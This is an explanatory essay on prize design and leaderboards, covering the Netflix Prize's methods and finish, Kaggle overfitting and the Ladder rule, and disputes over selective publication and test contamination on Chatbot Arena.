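Splitting the prize money can persuade an entrant to start, but it can also make her stop sooner. Suppose she can make two attempts at $10 each, and each has an 8% chance of winning a final prize of $100. An attempt is worth $8, so she doesn't try. If the organiser instead pays $30 for reaching an easier target on the first attempt, which she has a 40% chance of doing, and $70 for the final prize, her first attempt is worth $12 + $5.60 = $17.60. She now makes one attempt. But suppose her chance of winning the final prize is 12%. With a single prize, a second attempt is worth $12, so she makes it if the first fails. With the split prize, it is worth only $8.40, so she stops after one.

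Lemus and Marshall simulated six ways of splitting the prize money in the same 57 Kaggle contests. In the 2023 version of the paper, they report that a well-chosen split matched the results of a single final payment with 52% of the budget. An organiser who knows nothing about the contest in advance could pay 30% to the leader at the halfway point and 70% at the end. If the organiser can choose the date, the best general rule is to pay 25% about two-thirds of the way through. The most effective scheme combined a prize for the first entrant to reach a target score with another for the final winner.

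They tested two of these schemes on students in another randomised experiment. The combined scheme again did best, and it improved on a single final prize by more than the model had predicted. It requires the organiser to choose a sensible target, which is easier for a familiar kind of prediction problem than for a new one. The simulations also hold the number of entrants fixed, so they don't show whether early prizes would attract more people.

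Terwiesch and Xu show that if entrants are equally able and don't mind risk, they work hardest when the whole prize goes to first place. When ability varies, a second prize can be worthwhile because it gives weaker entrants something they might win.

### Working for reputation, jobs and enjoyment

Many people compete for very little money. Boudreau and colleagues reported in their 2011 paper that only about a third of TopCoder's short programming contests offered cash, and that the company's executives said they saw little difference in performance between contests with and without cash prizes. This was their impression, not an experimental result, but they had watched thousands of contests. Mike Lydon, the chief technology officer, said of the top members that "winning in the rooms and in the overall competition is everything".

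Part of the reward is a public skill rating, much like an Elo rating in chess. Companies such as Google, Microsoft and Facebook encouraged some job applicants to get one. Members also treated their ratings as a mark of status and discussed changes in each other's ratings on the site's message boards. The company tried to make the problems interesting in themselves, and many members seemed to like competing for its own sake. In Hudja and colleagues' four-player contests, students who described themselves as competitive paid for more draws, particularly when they were behind.

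Lemus and Marshall estimate that entrants' combined costs exceeded the prize in most of the 57 Kaggle contests they studied. They attribute this to wasteful rivalry, but entrants could also have been competing for more than the money. The cost estimate is probably too high, because it multiplies the number of submissions by the average cost of a submission. In the model, a team makes another submission only when the cost is low enough, so the submissions teams make should cost less than average.

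The evidence on motives is less direct for chess and robot soccer. Volunteers lend Stockfish their computers without pay, and its programmers see a measured result for every idea they submit and get public credit for the ones that succeed. In RoboCup, students learn to program robots, and some write their theses on the work, whether or not their team wins. A large cash prize would add little to some of these rewards.

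These motives should also make the number of entrants matter less. Only one person can win first prize, but someone who comes 20th out of 1,000 still has a result to show an employer. The number of entrants still has some effect, since average scores on TopCoder fell with more rivals even though everyone received a rating.

Reputation also affects whether people share code. Someone who wants recognition more than money can gain by publishing a good idea, but only if others give credit. Fabien Letouzey had come to doubt that they would when he closed the source of Fruit.

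## Merging rival solutions: the Netflix Prize

Brandyn Webb, who competed for the Netflix Prize as Simon Funk, published his method while he was near the top of the leaderboard. When the contest ended, a rival credited him in the blog post *Thanks and Congratulations* (2009), thanking him before anyone except Netflix itself.

Teams that predict film ratings can also use each other's work in a way that chess programmers can't. Two teams can average their predictions, without showing each other any code, and often get a better system than either had alone. The leading Netflix teams merged more and more as the contest went on, until two coalitions finished in a tie.

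The idea for the contest came from Netflix's chief executive, Reed Hastings. According to Bell, Bennett and colleagues (2009), in *The Million Dollar Programming Prize*, the company's researchers were curious about methods that academics had tested on a few million ratings at most, but a small team would have needed a long time to try them all on Netflix's billion or so. *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (Feuerverger, He and Khatri, 2012) reports that predicting each film's average rating gives a root mean squared error (RMSE) of about 1.05. Netflix's own system, Cinematch, scored 0.9525 on the test set, only about 9.5% better than this crude method. The target of 0.8572 required another improvement of roughly the same size.

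The scores below are for the quiz set, the half of the hidden ratings that Netflix used for the public leaderboard. Cinematch did slightly better on it than on the test set.

| Date | Entry | Quiz RMSE | Improvement on Cinematch |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2006 | Cinematch | 0.9514 | – |
| Autumn 2006 | Simon Funk | 0.9145 | 3.88% |
| April 2007 | Simon Funk | 0.8914 | 6.31% |
| October 2007 | BellKor (first Progress Prize) | 0.8712 | 8.43% |
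| Autumn 2008 | BellKor in BigChaos (second Progress Prize) | 0.8616 | 9.44% |
| Spring 2009 | BellKor and partners | 0.8598 | 9.63% |
| 26 July 2009 | BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos | 0.8554 | 10.09% |
| 26 July 2009 | The Ensemble | 0.8553 | 10.10% |

More than four-fifths of the final improvement came in the first year.

### Simon Funk's method

Less than a month into the contest, Funk jumped to fourth place, according to a press account quoted in *Netflix Weirdness* (Healy, 2008). Funk explained his method in a blog post that December. Green called the post "something of a bombshell" in *Is the Netflix Prize winnable?* (2007). He thought that most, if not all, of his fellow competitors were using some version of the method by May.

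The method is called matrix factorisation. The ratings form a table with a row for each customer and a column for each film, and about 99% of its cells are blank. The program describes every film by a short list of numbers, called factors, which might measure how serious it is or how much action it has. It describes every customer by a list of the same length, which measures how much that person likes each quality. The predicted rating of film i by customer u is

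$$\hat r_{ui} = \sum_{k} p_{uk}\, q_{ik}$$

where p stands for the customer's numbers and q for the film's. Nobody tells the program what the factors mean. It starts with random numbers, predicts a known rating, measures the error e (the actual rating minus the prediction), and adjusts both lists a little:

$$p_{uk} \leftarrow p_{uk} + \eta\,(e\, q_{ik} - \lambda\, p_{uk}), \qquad q_{ik} \leftarrow q_{ik} + \eta\,(e\, p_{uk} - \lambda\, q_{ik})$$

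The constant η sets the size of each step. The constant λ pulls the numbers towards zero, so that the program doesn't infer too much about someone who has rated only three films.

Most versions begin with simple averages. *The BellKor Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize* (Koren, 2009) gives an example. The average film gets 3.7 stars, *Titanic* gets 0.5 more than average, and a critical customer named Joe gives 0.3 less, so the starting prediction is 3.9. Suppose there is one factor, on which Joe has 0.6 and *Titanic* has 0.5. Their product adds 0.3, for a prediction of 4.2. If Joe actually gave the film 5 stars, the error is 0.8. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0, Joe's number rises to 0.64 and the film's to 0.548, and the new prediction is 4.25. The program does this for every known rating, then repeats the process. Funk trained one factor until it stopped improving, then fitted the next to the remaining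 errors. Feuerverger and colleagues could fit 40 factors in four to six hours on a desktop computer.

Healy found it hard to believe that Netflix had never tried this, since the underlying technique, singular value decomposition, was old and well known. But the textbook version needs a complete table, while Funk's procedure skips the blank cells. In *Big & Personal*, an account from inside Netflix, Amatriain (2013) credits Funk with a practical way to use the technique on very large datasets.

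Piatetsky-Shapiro (2007) wrote in *Interview with Simon Funk of the Netflix prize fame* that Funk was the only top-ten entrant who had freely published his code and ideas, and that perhaps hundreds of others had used them. Netflix also ran a forum where entrants exchanged ideas and sometimes code. Entrants could start from a working version of the method that most influenced the contest, though they could not copy the current leader's program. Donoho's description of the contest as one without shared code therefore needs qualifying.

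### Publishing as a condition of the prize

The rules required each year's Progress Prize winner to describe its system in a public paper. BellKor, a team of three researchers at AT&T Labs, won in 2007 with a blend of 107 sets of predictions. Many came from factor models and many from "neighbourhood" models, which predict someone's rating of a film from that person's ratings of similar films. Bell and colleagues explain that the two make different mistakes. Factor models capture broad tastes but miss strong links between a few films, such as the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy. Neighbourhood models catch those links but ignore much of what a customer has rated. The team also found that knowing which films a person had rated was useful, regardless of the scores, because people don't choose films at random.

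In 2008 BellKor won again, this time with BigChaos, a team of two Austrian researchers. KDnuggets' *Netflix Progress Prize 2008 awarded to team BellKor in BigChaos* (2008) confirms the 9.44% improvement and the publication of two more papers.

The best evidence that these papers spread methods comes from Pragmatic Theory, a Canadian team of two. Their post *8756* (PragmaticTheory, 2009) describes rebuilding a model from BellKor's 2008 paper. The team's version had an error of 0.8790, compared with the published 0.8789. They then combined it with a model of their own and reached 0.8756, which they believed was the best reported result for a model without blending. Unlike the papers that took Joseph Sill weeks of guesswork, BellKor's evidently had enough detail for a strong team to reproduce the model. It may not have had enough for everyone, since commenters on the post asked for advice on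 settings and starting values.

This disclosure was much weaker than TopCoder's open-code rule. It happened once a year and applied only to the winner, and the other entrants received a paper while the source code went to Netflix. BellKor kept its lead despite the disclosure, and its members were on the winning team in all three years, although they needed partners in the last two.

### Why blending works

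Suppose two models are equally accurate, with an RMSE of σ, and their errors have a correlation of ρ. When one model's prediction is too high and the other's too low, averaging them cancels part of the error. The average has an RMSE of

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}$$

If two models each have an error of 0.90 and their errors have a correlation of 0.9, averaging their predictions gives an error of 0.90 × √0.95, or about 0.877. That reduction is nearly a quarter of the gap between Cinematch's error and the error needed to win the prize.

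With n equally good models, the formula becomes σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n), so no number of models can bring the error below σ√ρ. The table shows the result when each model has an error of 0.90.

| Correlation between errors | 2 models | 10 models | 100 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.877 | 0.859 | 0.854 |
| 0.95 | 0.889 | 0.880 | 0.877 |
| 0.99 | 0.898 | 0.896 | 0.896 |

Real correlations were at the high end. Amatriain reports that blending a factor model with an error of 0.8914 and a neural network with an error of 0.8990 gave an error of about 0.88. If the two had equal weights, their errors had a correlation of about 0.93. By the end of the contest, there was less to gain from blending. Feuerverger and colleagues report that a 50/50 blend of the two finalists, each with an error of 0.8567 on the test set, would have had an error of 0.8555, which implies a correlation of about 0.994.

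This is probably partly because people rate films inconsistently. If someone gives a film 3 stars on a bad day but would have given it 4 on another, every model makes much the same error. As models improve, this shared error makes up more of their remaining error. The published papers may also have contributed, since they improved everyone's models but made them more alike.

An accurate model can therefore be less useful to a blend than a mediocre one. If a model has an error of 0.88, averaging it with an equally good one whose errors have a correlation of 0.99 with its own lowers the error only to 0.878. Adding a worse model instead, with an error of 0.92 but a correlation of 0.9, lowers the error to 0.873 when the worse model has a weight of 28%. Pragmatic Theory improved their best single model to an error of 0.8732 and likewise found that it added almost nothing to their blend. In a 2007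 paper quoted in *bellkor algorithm overview* (2008), BellKor advised entrants to look for "substantially different approaches, rather than refining a single technique".

Some entrants eventually made individual models less accurate to improve the blend of all their models. *The BigChaos Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize* (Töscher, Jahrer and Bell, 2009) describes how BigChaos trained 101 models one after another, stopping each one when its blend with all the earlier models was best. This often meant training a model past the point where it was most accurate on its own. Koren let some models overfit the training data for the same reason.

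Most of the gain still came from a few models. In 2007, combining three of BellKor's results gave an improvement of about 7.6%, and 11 gave 8%. The other 96 added less than half a percentage point. Töscher and colleagues report that 18 results were enough to pass 10% in 2009, but that number understates the work, because 11 of the 18 were already blends of other models.

A fixed set of weights also wastes information, since one model may do better on people with thousands of ratings and another on newcomers. Sill, Takacs and colleagues (2009), in *Feature-Weighted Linear Stacking*, describe how The Ensemble let the weights vary:

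$$\text{prediction} = \sum_i \Big(\sum_j v_{ij} f_j\Big)\, g_i$$

Here gᵢ is the prediction of model i, fⱼ is a fact about the customer or film, and vᵢⱼ is a number the program learns. For example, a neighbourhood model might get a weight of 0.3 for someone who has rated ten films and 0.5 for someone who has rated a thousand. The formula is still linear in the vᵢⱼ, so a computer can fit it quickly and reliably.

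### Getting the weights from the leaderboard

To weight a blend well, a team has to know how closely each model's predictions match the true ratings. Netflix had released about 1.4 million known ratings, called the probe set, for this kind of testing. The eventual winners used the probe set, but they also used their leaderboard scores to work out the weights for the final blend.

The trick rests on a simple identity. If x is a prediction and y the true rating, then

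$$xy = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(x^2 + y^2 - (y-x)^2\right)$$

Averaged over the quiz set, the left side measures how well the model tracks the hidden ratings. The team could calculate the average of x² from its own predictions. It knew the variance of the true quiz ratings, 1.274, and the average of (y − x)² is the square of the RMSE on the leaderboard. Suppose a model's predictions have a variance of 0.5 and an RMSE of 0.90. With the means subtracted, the average of xy is (0.5 + 1.274 − 0.81)/2, or 0.482. Once it had this figure for every model, the team could use ordinary regression to find the best weights for combining the models on the quiz set, without seeing any of the quiz ratings.

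The weights can also fit the quirks of the quiz set. Töscher and colleagues estimated that blending 800 models in this way would make the quiz error about 0.0007 lower than the test error. Shrinking the weights towards zero reduced this gap by roughly 0.0003. Even with a 10.09% improvement on the quiz set, they couldn't be sure they had passed 10% on the test set.

### Mergers and the finish

Blending made mergers easy, because a team only had to hand over files of predictions. The first big mergers came on the last full day before the 2007 Progress Prize deadline. Bell and colleagues recall that the teams in fifth and sixth place combined and moved up to second. BellKor responded with its best entry, which it had been saving, but two other rivals merged and tied it with an entry submitted 72 seconds earlier, which would have won if the tie had stood. BellKor declined several offers to merge,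 used its one remaining submission, and won by 8.43% to 8.38%.

Lower-ranked teams had the most to gain from merging, since a share of the prize was worth more to them than a tiny chance of winning all of it. But even BellKor needed help by 2008, when the winning entry was a linear blend of its results and those of BigChaos (Töscher and Jahrer, 2008). Pragmatic Theory joined them in 2009 to form BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, whose seven members didn't all meet until the award ceremony.

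The teams exchanged ideas as well as predictions. Pragmatic Theory had noticed that the number of films someone rates in one day helps predict the ratings. When Koren added this to a simple model based on averages, its error fell from 0.9555 to 0.9278, although the benefit was much smaller in models that already accounted for individual taste.

On 26 June 2009 the team passed 10% on the quiz set, which gave everyone else 30 days to beat it. Koren writes that a new model was unlikely to make a difference by then, so his team worked mostly on better blending. *Netflix Prize contest dramatic finish* (Piatetsky-Shapiro, 2009) describes how many of the teams behind the leader merged to form The Ensemble, which took first place on the leaderboard with about a day left. Sill, a member, had been working alone in his apartment and ended up on a team with people from 11 countries.

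BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos tied The Ensemble shortly before the deadline. Twenty minutes later, with four minutes left, The Ensemble submitted an entry 0.0001 better on the quiz set, according to Gizmodo (2009). But both teams scored 0.8567 on the test set, an improvement of 10.06%. The rules counted only four decimal places and broke ties in favor of the earlier entry, so BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos won the million dollars.

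The winners were ahead by 0.856704 to 0.856714 when the scores were taken to six decimal places. *Thanks and Congratulations* suggested that The Ensemble had overfitted the quiz set slightly more than the winners had. That is possible, but the gap is too small to tell. With 1.4 million test ratings and errors as similar as theirs, chance alone would typically separate two equally good systems by about 0.00008, eight times the actual difference.

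### What Netflix used

Netflix never used the winning blend in its service. It did use two methods from BellKor's 2007 entry, the factor model and the neural network, which scored about 0.88 when blended. Its engineers first had to make them handle more than 5 billion ratings instead of 100 million, and update as customers added new ones. Amatriain wrote in 2013 that both were still in use. Together they improved on Cinematch by about 7.5%, roughly three-quarters of the improvement from the final blend of some 800 models. Netflix tested some of the newer methods but decided the extra accuracy wasn't worth the engineering effort.

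Netflix's business had also changed. Techdirt's *Why Netflix Never Implemented The Algorithm That Won* quotes the company's explanation that DVD renters chose carefully because swapping a disc took more than a day. People who stream can try several films in an evening, and Netflix can see which ones they finish. Predicting star ratings became only one part of deciding what to show viewers.

Even for DVDs, the practical gain may have been modest. Slee (2007) estimated how often a predicted rating would fall within one star of the real one if errors followed a normal distribution. By his method, Cinematch's predictions would be that close for about 7.1 films in ten, and a prize-winning system's for 7.6. The score could also improve without better recommendations. Koren's model based on averages had an error of 0.9278, easily beating Cinematch, but he points out that such a model can't personalise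 recommendations because it ignores how well a film matches a customer's taste.

The wider field probably gained more from the final two years than Netflix did. Koren saw a clear rise in publications on recommender systems and thought that some of the best algorithms came directly from the contest's data. He also concluded that modelling the averages carefully mattered at least as much as inventing sophisticated methods. Jahrer and Töscher, in *Combining Predictions for an accurate Recommender*, later released blending software that others could use. *Thanks and Congratulations* credits the contest with teaching several hundred people or more to apply machine learning to a large real-world problem, and reports many requests for help from businesses. These judgements come from people who enjoyed the contest and did well in it, and nobody knows how much of this research would have happened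 anyway.

Netflix got the work cheaply. BellKor reported spending more than 2,000 hours on its 2007 entry, so its $50,000 prize came to less than $25 an hour. Nearly all of the other 5,100 or so teams received nothing.

### The cancelled second contest

Netflix soon announced a sequel, on predicting the tastes of people who seldom rate films. According to Popular Science's *Netflix Awards $1 Million Prize For Improved Recommendations Engine* (2009), entrants would have used demographic information and rental histories to compete for two prizes of $500,000. The contest never took place. Feuerverger and colleagues write that Netflix cancelled it because it feared legal consequences, after researchers pointed out that some customers in the original data might be identifiable. They cite a 2008 paper by Narayanan and Shmatikov for the argument.

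Netflix had left out customers' names and altered some of the ratings and dates, but a list of films can identify someone almost as well as a name. Anyone who knows a few films that a person has rated, perhaps from a public review site, can search for a matching record and read the rest of that person's ratings. The average film had ratings from about 1.2% of the 480,000 customers. If people chose films independently, the expected number of customers who had rated any four such films would be about 0.01, so a match would almost certainly be the right person. Chance matches are more likely in practice because tastes overlap and popular films have far more ratings, but the dates of the ratings help narrow the search.

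The second contest's demographic information would have made people easier to identify. Netflix had already closed the download page for the first dataset in July 2009, but by then thousands of entrants had copies.

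## How scores can rise faster than ability

The Netflix Prize winners did almost exactly as well on the secret test set as on the quiz set used for the public leaderboard. On other leaderboards, the gap between score and ability can be much wider. Entrants may tune their systems to the test items or publish only their luckiest results. Their systems may have trained on the test material, or the score may not measure something users need.

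### Climbing a leaderboard by guessing

Kaggle divides each contest's hidden test data into two parts. It uses the public part to calculate leaderboard scores during the contest and the private part to decide the final ranking. In the Heritage Health Prize, which ran from 2011 to 2013, the public part was 30% of the data and the private part 70%. According to Lemus and Marshall, entrants know the percentages but not which items belong to which part.

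The private part protects the final result from adaptive overfitting, in which entrants use the scores from earlier submissions to fit the quirks of the test items. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes how an entrant could do this without looking at the data. Suppose the public part has 4,000 yes-or-no items. The entrant submits random answers many times and keeps every submission that gets at least half right. In the final submission, the entrant answers each item the way most of the kept submissions did.

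A random submission gets 50% right on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.8 percentage points, so the kept ones average about 50.6%. Each of them leans very slightly towards the right answer on the public items, and the majority vote adds up these small leans. After k submissions on n items, the final entry's share of right answers is roughly

$$\frac{1}{2} + 0.225\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}$$

With 500 submissions and 4,000 items, the entry scores about 58% on the public items but still gets only about half of the private items right. The false gain would double with four times as many submissions and halve with four times as many items.

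Kaggle tried to make overfitting harder by limiting how often people could submit and by rounding the scores. The limit slows the attack, but rounding to five decimal places does almost nothing, because the attack works as long as the rounding error is smaller than about 1/√n, where n is the number of items. For 4,000 items, that is about 0.016.

### The Ladder rule

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to show a new score only when it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise the leaderboard repeats the old score. An attacker who submits random answers soon stops learning anything, because each lucky result raises the mark that the next one has to beat. Blum and Hardt prove that the error in the best score shown is, with high probability, at most of the order of

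$$\left(\frac{\ln(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

With 4,000 items, raising the number of submissions from 500 to 50,000 increases this limit by only about 10%. Under the ordinary rule, going from 500 submissions to 2,000 would roughly double the error caused by the guessing attack, from about 8 percentage points to about 16.

Blum and Hardt also give a version that calculates the margin from the submissions, for organisers who don't know in advance what margin to use. The new entry has to win by s/√n, where s is the standard deviation, across items, of the difference between the two entries' errors. If exactly one of the two entries is right on 80 of the 4,000 items, the new entry needs about nine more right answers than the old one. This is a much weaker standard than Fishtest's, because a single worthless change would pass about 15% of the time.

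They tried the rule on 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest about photo quality. The rankings hardly changed, and nobody in the top ten moved by more than two places. Most of the top ten scores were too close to separate anyway. After a correction for the number of comparisons, only the entries ranked eighth and ninth scored significantly differently from the leader on the private data.

The rule has drawbacks. Someone who makes a real but small improvement gets no sign of it, and *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a weakness that allows severe overfitting when the test set is small. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) shows that a randomised version lowers the worst-case error from the order of 1/n^(1/3) to 1/n^0.4, where n is the number of test items. Ignoring constants, this is a drop from 0.046 to 0.025 for 10,000 items.

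### Why Kaggle's scores mostly hold up

In practice, Kaggle entrants seem to overfit very little. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 classification contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. It focused on the 34 contests scored by accuracy, the share of items an entry gets right. In most of these, the average gap between public and private accuracy was under two percentage points, and the public score was higher about as often as the private one.

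Five contests had larger gaps, and all five had an obvious defect. In one, the organiser hadn't split the data randomly. Three had a public or private set of 90 to 209 items, and the fifth had about 4,000 items from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum for an accuracy contest.

The best entries did show some overfitting. In a contest to predict which insurance policy customers would buy, the top tenth of submissions scored about one percentage point worse on the private data than on the public data. Across the contests examined most closely, gaps too large to be chance were most common among the top entries and least common among teams' first submissions, as one would expect if teams were gradually fitting the public data. But in another contest the top entries scored about a point better on the private data, so not every gap is overfitting.

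In Lemus and Marshall's 57 contests, public and private scores had a correlation of 0.99. That figure covers all entries, from the weakest to the winners, but it still allows a typical discrepancy of about 14% of the overall spread in scores, which could easily be larger than the gaps between the leaders. Correlation also wouldn't reveal an error that raised every public score by the same amount. In about 21% of the contests, the eventual winner was outside the public top three. Such changes in rank don't require overfitting, since small random differences can reorder nearly equal entries. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) likewise finds that public and private scores generally rise and fall together, with some exceptions.

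The problem is much smaller than the theory allows because the guessing attack is a worst case that hardly anyone wants to carry out. Kaggle awards prizes based on private scores, so an entrant who overfits the public ones mostly misleads herself. This also limits what we can conclude from the Kaggle record about benchmarks that have no private set, where someone could gain a reputation from an inflated score.

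Ordinary entrants may also follow something like the Ladder rule without knowing it. Blum and Hardt point out that if people use the leaderboard only to check whether their latest attempt clearly beats their best one, they take very little information from it.

Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) add in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* that most models are too similar for their scores to vary much independently by chance. They studied 66 models for ImageNet, a well-known test of image recognition. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. When one model gets a luckily high score on a test set, similar models usually do too, so trying another adds little chance of a fluke. For models chosen without looking at their scores, the standard calculation guarantees with 95% confidence that a test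 set of 50,000 images can measure about 257,000 of them to within one percentage point. Allowing for similarity raises that number about fourfold. Copying between contest entrants therefore makes a test set last longer, although it reduces the variety of entries.

### Publishing the best of many tries

A company that enters several versions of a system and publishes only the best result can benefit from luck, even if it fits none of them to the test. This practice led to a public dispute in 2025 over Chatbot Arena (also called LMArena, now Arena), a website that ranks AI models by popular vote. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The operators turn the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which predicts results from differences in rating, much like the Elo formula.

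*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that companies could test unreleased models on Arena under false names and keep the scores private. Between January and March 2025, the researchers counted 27 such variants from Meta, all shortly before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which also enters models on Arena, and they acknowledge this.

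Suppose a company tests 27 equally good variants and each score contains random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. By the formula for the best of n entrants, the luckiest variant should appear about 20 points better than it is. Errors of this size occur in practice. Singh and colleagues secretly entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, each with a 95% margin of about 20 points. Four models from other companies or laboratories ranked between the two copies, so each could have gained or lost a place depending on which copy counted.

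Variants usually differ in quality as well as luck, so some of the winner's lead is real. If their true ratings have a standard deviation of t and the random error has one of s, the real share of the winner's lead over the average variant is, on average,

$$\frac{t^2}{t^2 + s^2}$$

If true ability and luck each have a standard deviation of 10 points, the top scorer among 27 entrants will appear to be about 28 points above average but will really be only about 14 points above it.

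Arena replied that helping companies find their best models was a good thing. It also said that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could submit as many variants as its capacity allowed. It argued that the two scores for identical copies were within the expected noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a company exploits noise when it chooses the best of many scores.

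Singh and colleagues had also simulated the effect, but their paper gives inconsistent results, with a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants in one place and about 100 from ten in another. Arena objected that they had chosen the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily. It put the real advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, which implies a random error of about 5 points per score. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, so it would be about 8.5 points after 1,000 votes, and the best of 27 equally good variants would gain about 17 points. Much of the disagreement depends on how many votes each variant receives.

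Arena said the bias disappears as new votes arrive, but this happens gradually. If a lucky score based on 1,000 votes is 17 points too high and the model then receives 3,000 fresh votes, the combined score is still about 4 points too high. Counting only the fresh votes removes the bias at once. In July 2026, Arena recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes cast since the start of that month, although its *Leaderboard Changelog* doesn't give this bias as the reason.

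Arena has changed some of its rules. Since September 2025, models tested anonymously before release have carried a "preliminary" tag until they receive enough fresh votes. By April 2026, a company that wanted a score listed before release had to confirm in writing that the tested model was identical to the one it would release, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026). If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

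Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to go further by publishing every score and limiting each company to, for example, three private variants at a time. Arena's rules in late October 2026, set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still let companies test several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a model before its test was finished. Arena can't stop or pause the test of a public model once it has begun, so selective publication is now possible mainly before release.

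### Training on the test

Each private variant a company tests also gives it more of the requests that Arena's visitors type. Singh and colleagues received 5.9% of the requests with one variant and 19.4% with three. A company can train its next model on these requests and raise that model's score, even if the model gets no better at anything else.

The danger of scores outpacing ability is greater with a fixed benchmark. Language models learn from enormous collections of text, much of it from the web, where people often post test questions with the answers. A model that has seen them can recall an answer instead of working it out. Withholding the answers helps, but a company that runs its own model still receives every question the testers send.

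Anyone with access to the training data can search it for long runs of words from the test. This catches exact copies but misses translations and reworded questions. When the data are secret, as they usually are, testers can compare a model's scores on published questions and on new ones written after its training ended. Suppose a model gets 80% of 500 published questions right and 70% of 500 new ones. The margin of error on the difference is about 5 percentage points, so the gap is unlikely to be chance, but the new questions might be harder. Testers can check this by giving both sets to several models. If most score 3 points lower on the new questions and one scores 10 points lower, that model's training data probably included some of the published questions.

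Singh and colleagues gave several copies of a model the same amount of additional training but varied the share of it that came from Arena conversations. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 requests taken from Arena, with another language model as the judge. The win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% with 70% Arena data, which would be a gain of about 200 points under the Elo formula. The Arena data did little to improve the model's performance on other tasks.

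Arena objected that ArenaHard uses no human votes, so the result doesn't show how much a model would gain on the real leaderboard. Singh and colleagues had already noted that the two have a correlation of 98.6%, but most of the models behind that figure weren't trained on Arena-style requests. A model trained on them might improve more in an automatic judge's ratings than in people's. The experiment is better evidence about ArenaHard and similar tests, since a modest change in training data more than doubled the ArenaHard score.

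### Scoring the wrong thing

A leaderboard can have plenty of fresh, secret test items and still reward the wrong quality. This is a problem of construct validity, which is how well a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) examines construct validity in machine learning, where it matters more than in most fields because researchers largely justify a new method by showing that it beats the best previous score.

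Arena corrected two clear cases of this in the autumn of 2026, both on its leaderboard for AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. Its "steerability" score measured how often an agent fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out. Suppose one agent makes 100 mistakes and fixes 80 when corrected, while another makes 10 and fixes 7. The first scores 80% and the second 70%, although the first leaves 20 mistakes unfixed and the second only 3. Since 30 September, the score has covered every turn that Arena can judge, so an agent also gets credit for being right the first time.

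The other score measured how quickly an agent recovered from errors on the command line, where it types instructions to a computer. The score gave no credit to agents that made no errors, and it counted any successful command after a failure as a recovery, even if the two were unrelated. On 12 October, Arena replaced it with the number of failures per command, and many models' rankings changed.

People may also vote for an answer because it is friendly or well laid out, and a visitor who doesn't know the subject can't easily tell whether it is correct. In April 2025 the operators said that the Llama 4 model Meta had entered was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). They added the publicly downloadable version as a separate entry. A critic quoted by The Decoder said that Claude 3.5 was among the strongest models for everyday use but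 ranked much lower on the site, while some small models that knew little about the world were near the top. This is one person's impression, though he had used the models for real work.

If the operators know about a bias, they can sometimes measure it and subtract it. In some of its votes, Arena found that people favoured the answer on the left. It corrected for this by adding a term to the formula for the chance that the left-hand model wins:

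$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a - b + c)}}$$

Here a and b are the strengths of the left-hand and right-hand models, and c is the advantage of being on the left. If c is 0.1, the left-hand model beats an equally good rival 52.5% of the time. The computer estimates c and the models' strengths together from all the votes, so the final scores don't include this advantage.

People can correct scores only for biases they have noticed, and votes don't capture some things that matter to users, just as Netflix's star ratings didn't. The best check is whether a higher score leads to better results in use, but testing that is slower and more expensive than running a benchmark.

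### Wrong rankings and wrong trends

A leaderboard can rank models correctly but give the wrong picture of how fast AI is improving, or the reverse. The ranking matters to someone choosing between two models, while the trend matters to someone measuring progress.

Selective publication distorts the ranking of models more than the long-term rise in scores. An undeserved 20 points can move a model past several close rivals, but it accounts for only a tenth of a 200-point rise in the leading score. The effect also can't keep adding much to the trend, because going from 27 equally good variants to 270 would increase a company's expected advantage by only about 8 points. Random error similarly reorders nearly equal entries but averages out over a long series of scores.

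Leaked test material can exaggerate progress over time even when it leaves the ranking of models correct. Suppose the best model's true accuracy rises from 60% to 70% in two years, while copies of the test questions spread across the web. If recalled answers add 1 point to the first score and 6 to the second, the measured scores are 61% and 76%, a gain of 15 points instead of 10. The ranking at any one time could still be right if every company had collected the same web pages. If only some of them had, the ranking would be wrong too.

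Inflated scores don't distort the trend if the inflation stays constant. Mania and colleagues describe a study in which other researchers built new test sets for the image benchmarks ImageNet and CIFAR-10 using the original procedures. Accuracy generally fell, but models that had done better on the old images also did better on the new ones. People had overestimated the models' accuracy on new images, but they had been right about which models were better and that newer ones had improved. Roelofs and colleagues caution that the fall may have come from differences between the old and new images rather than from overfitting.

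Developers may raise a score that measures the wrong thing year after year while users notice little change. Correcting the score then makes old and new results incomparable unless someone recalculates the old ones. Arena said it would publish recalculated scores for both of the agent measures it changed. Ratings from votes pose a further difficulty because they measure only differences between models. In November 2026, Arena introduced what it calls stable score anchoring for its agent leaderboard, according to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes*.

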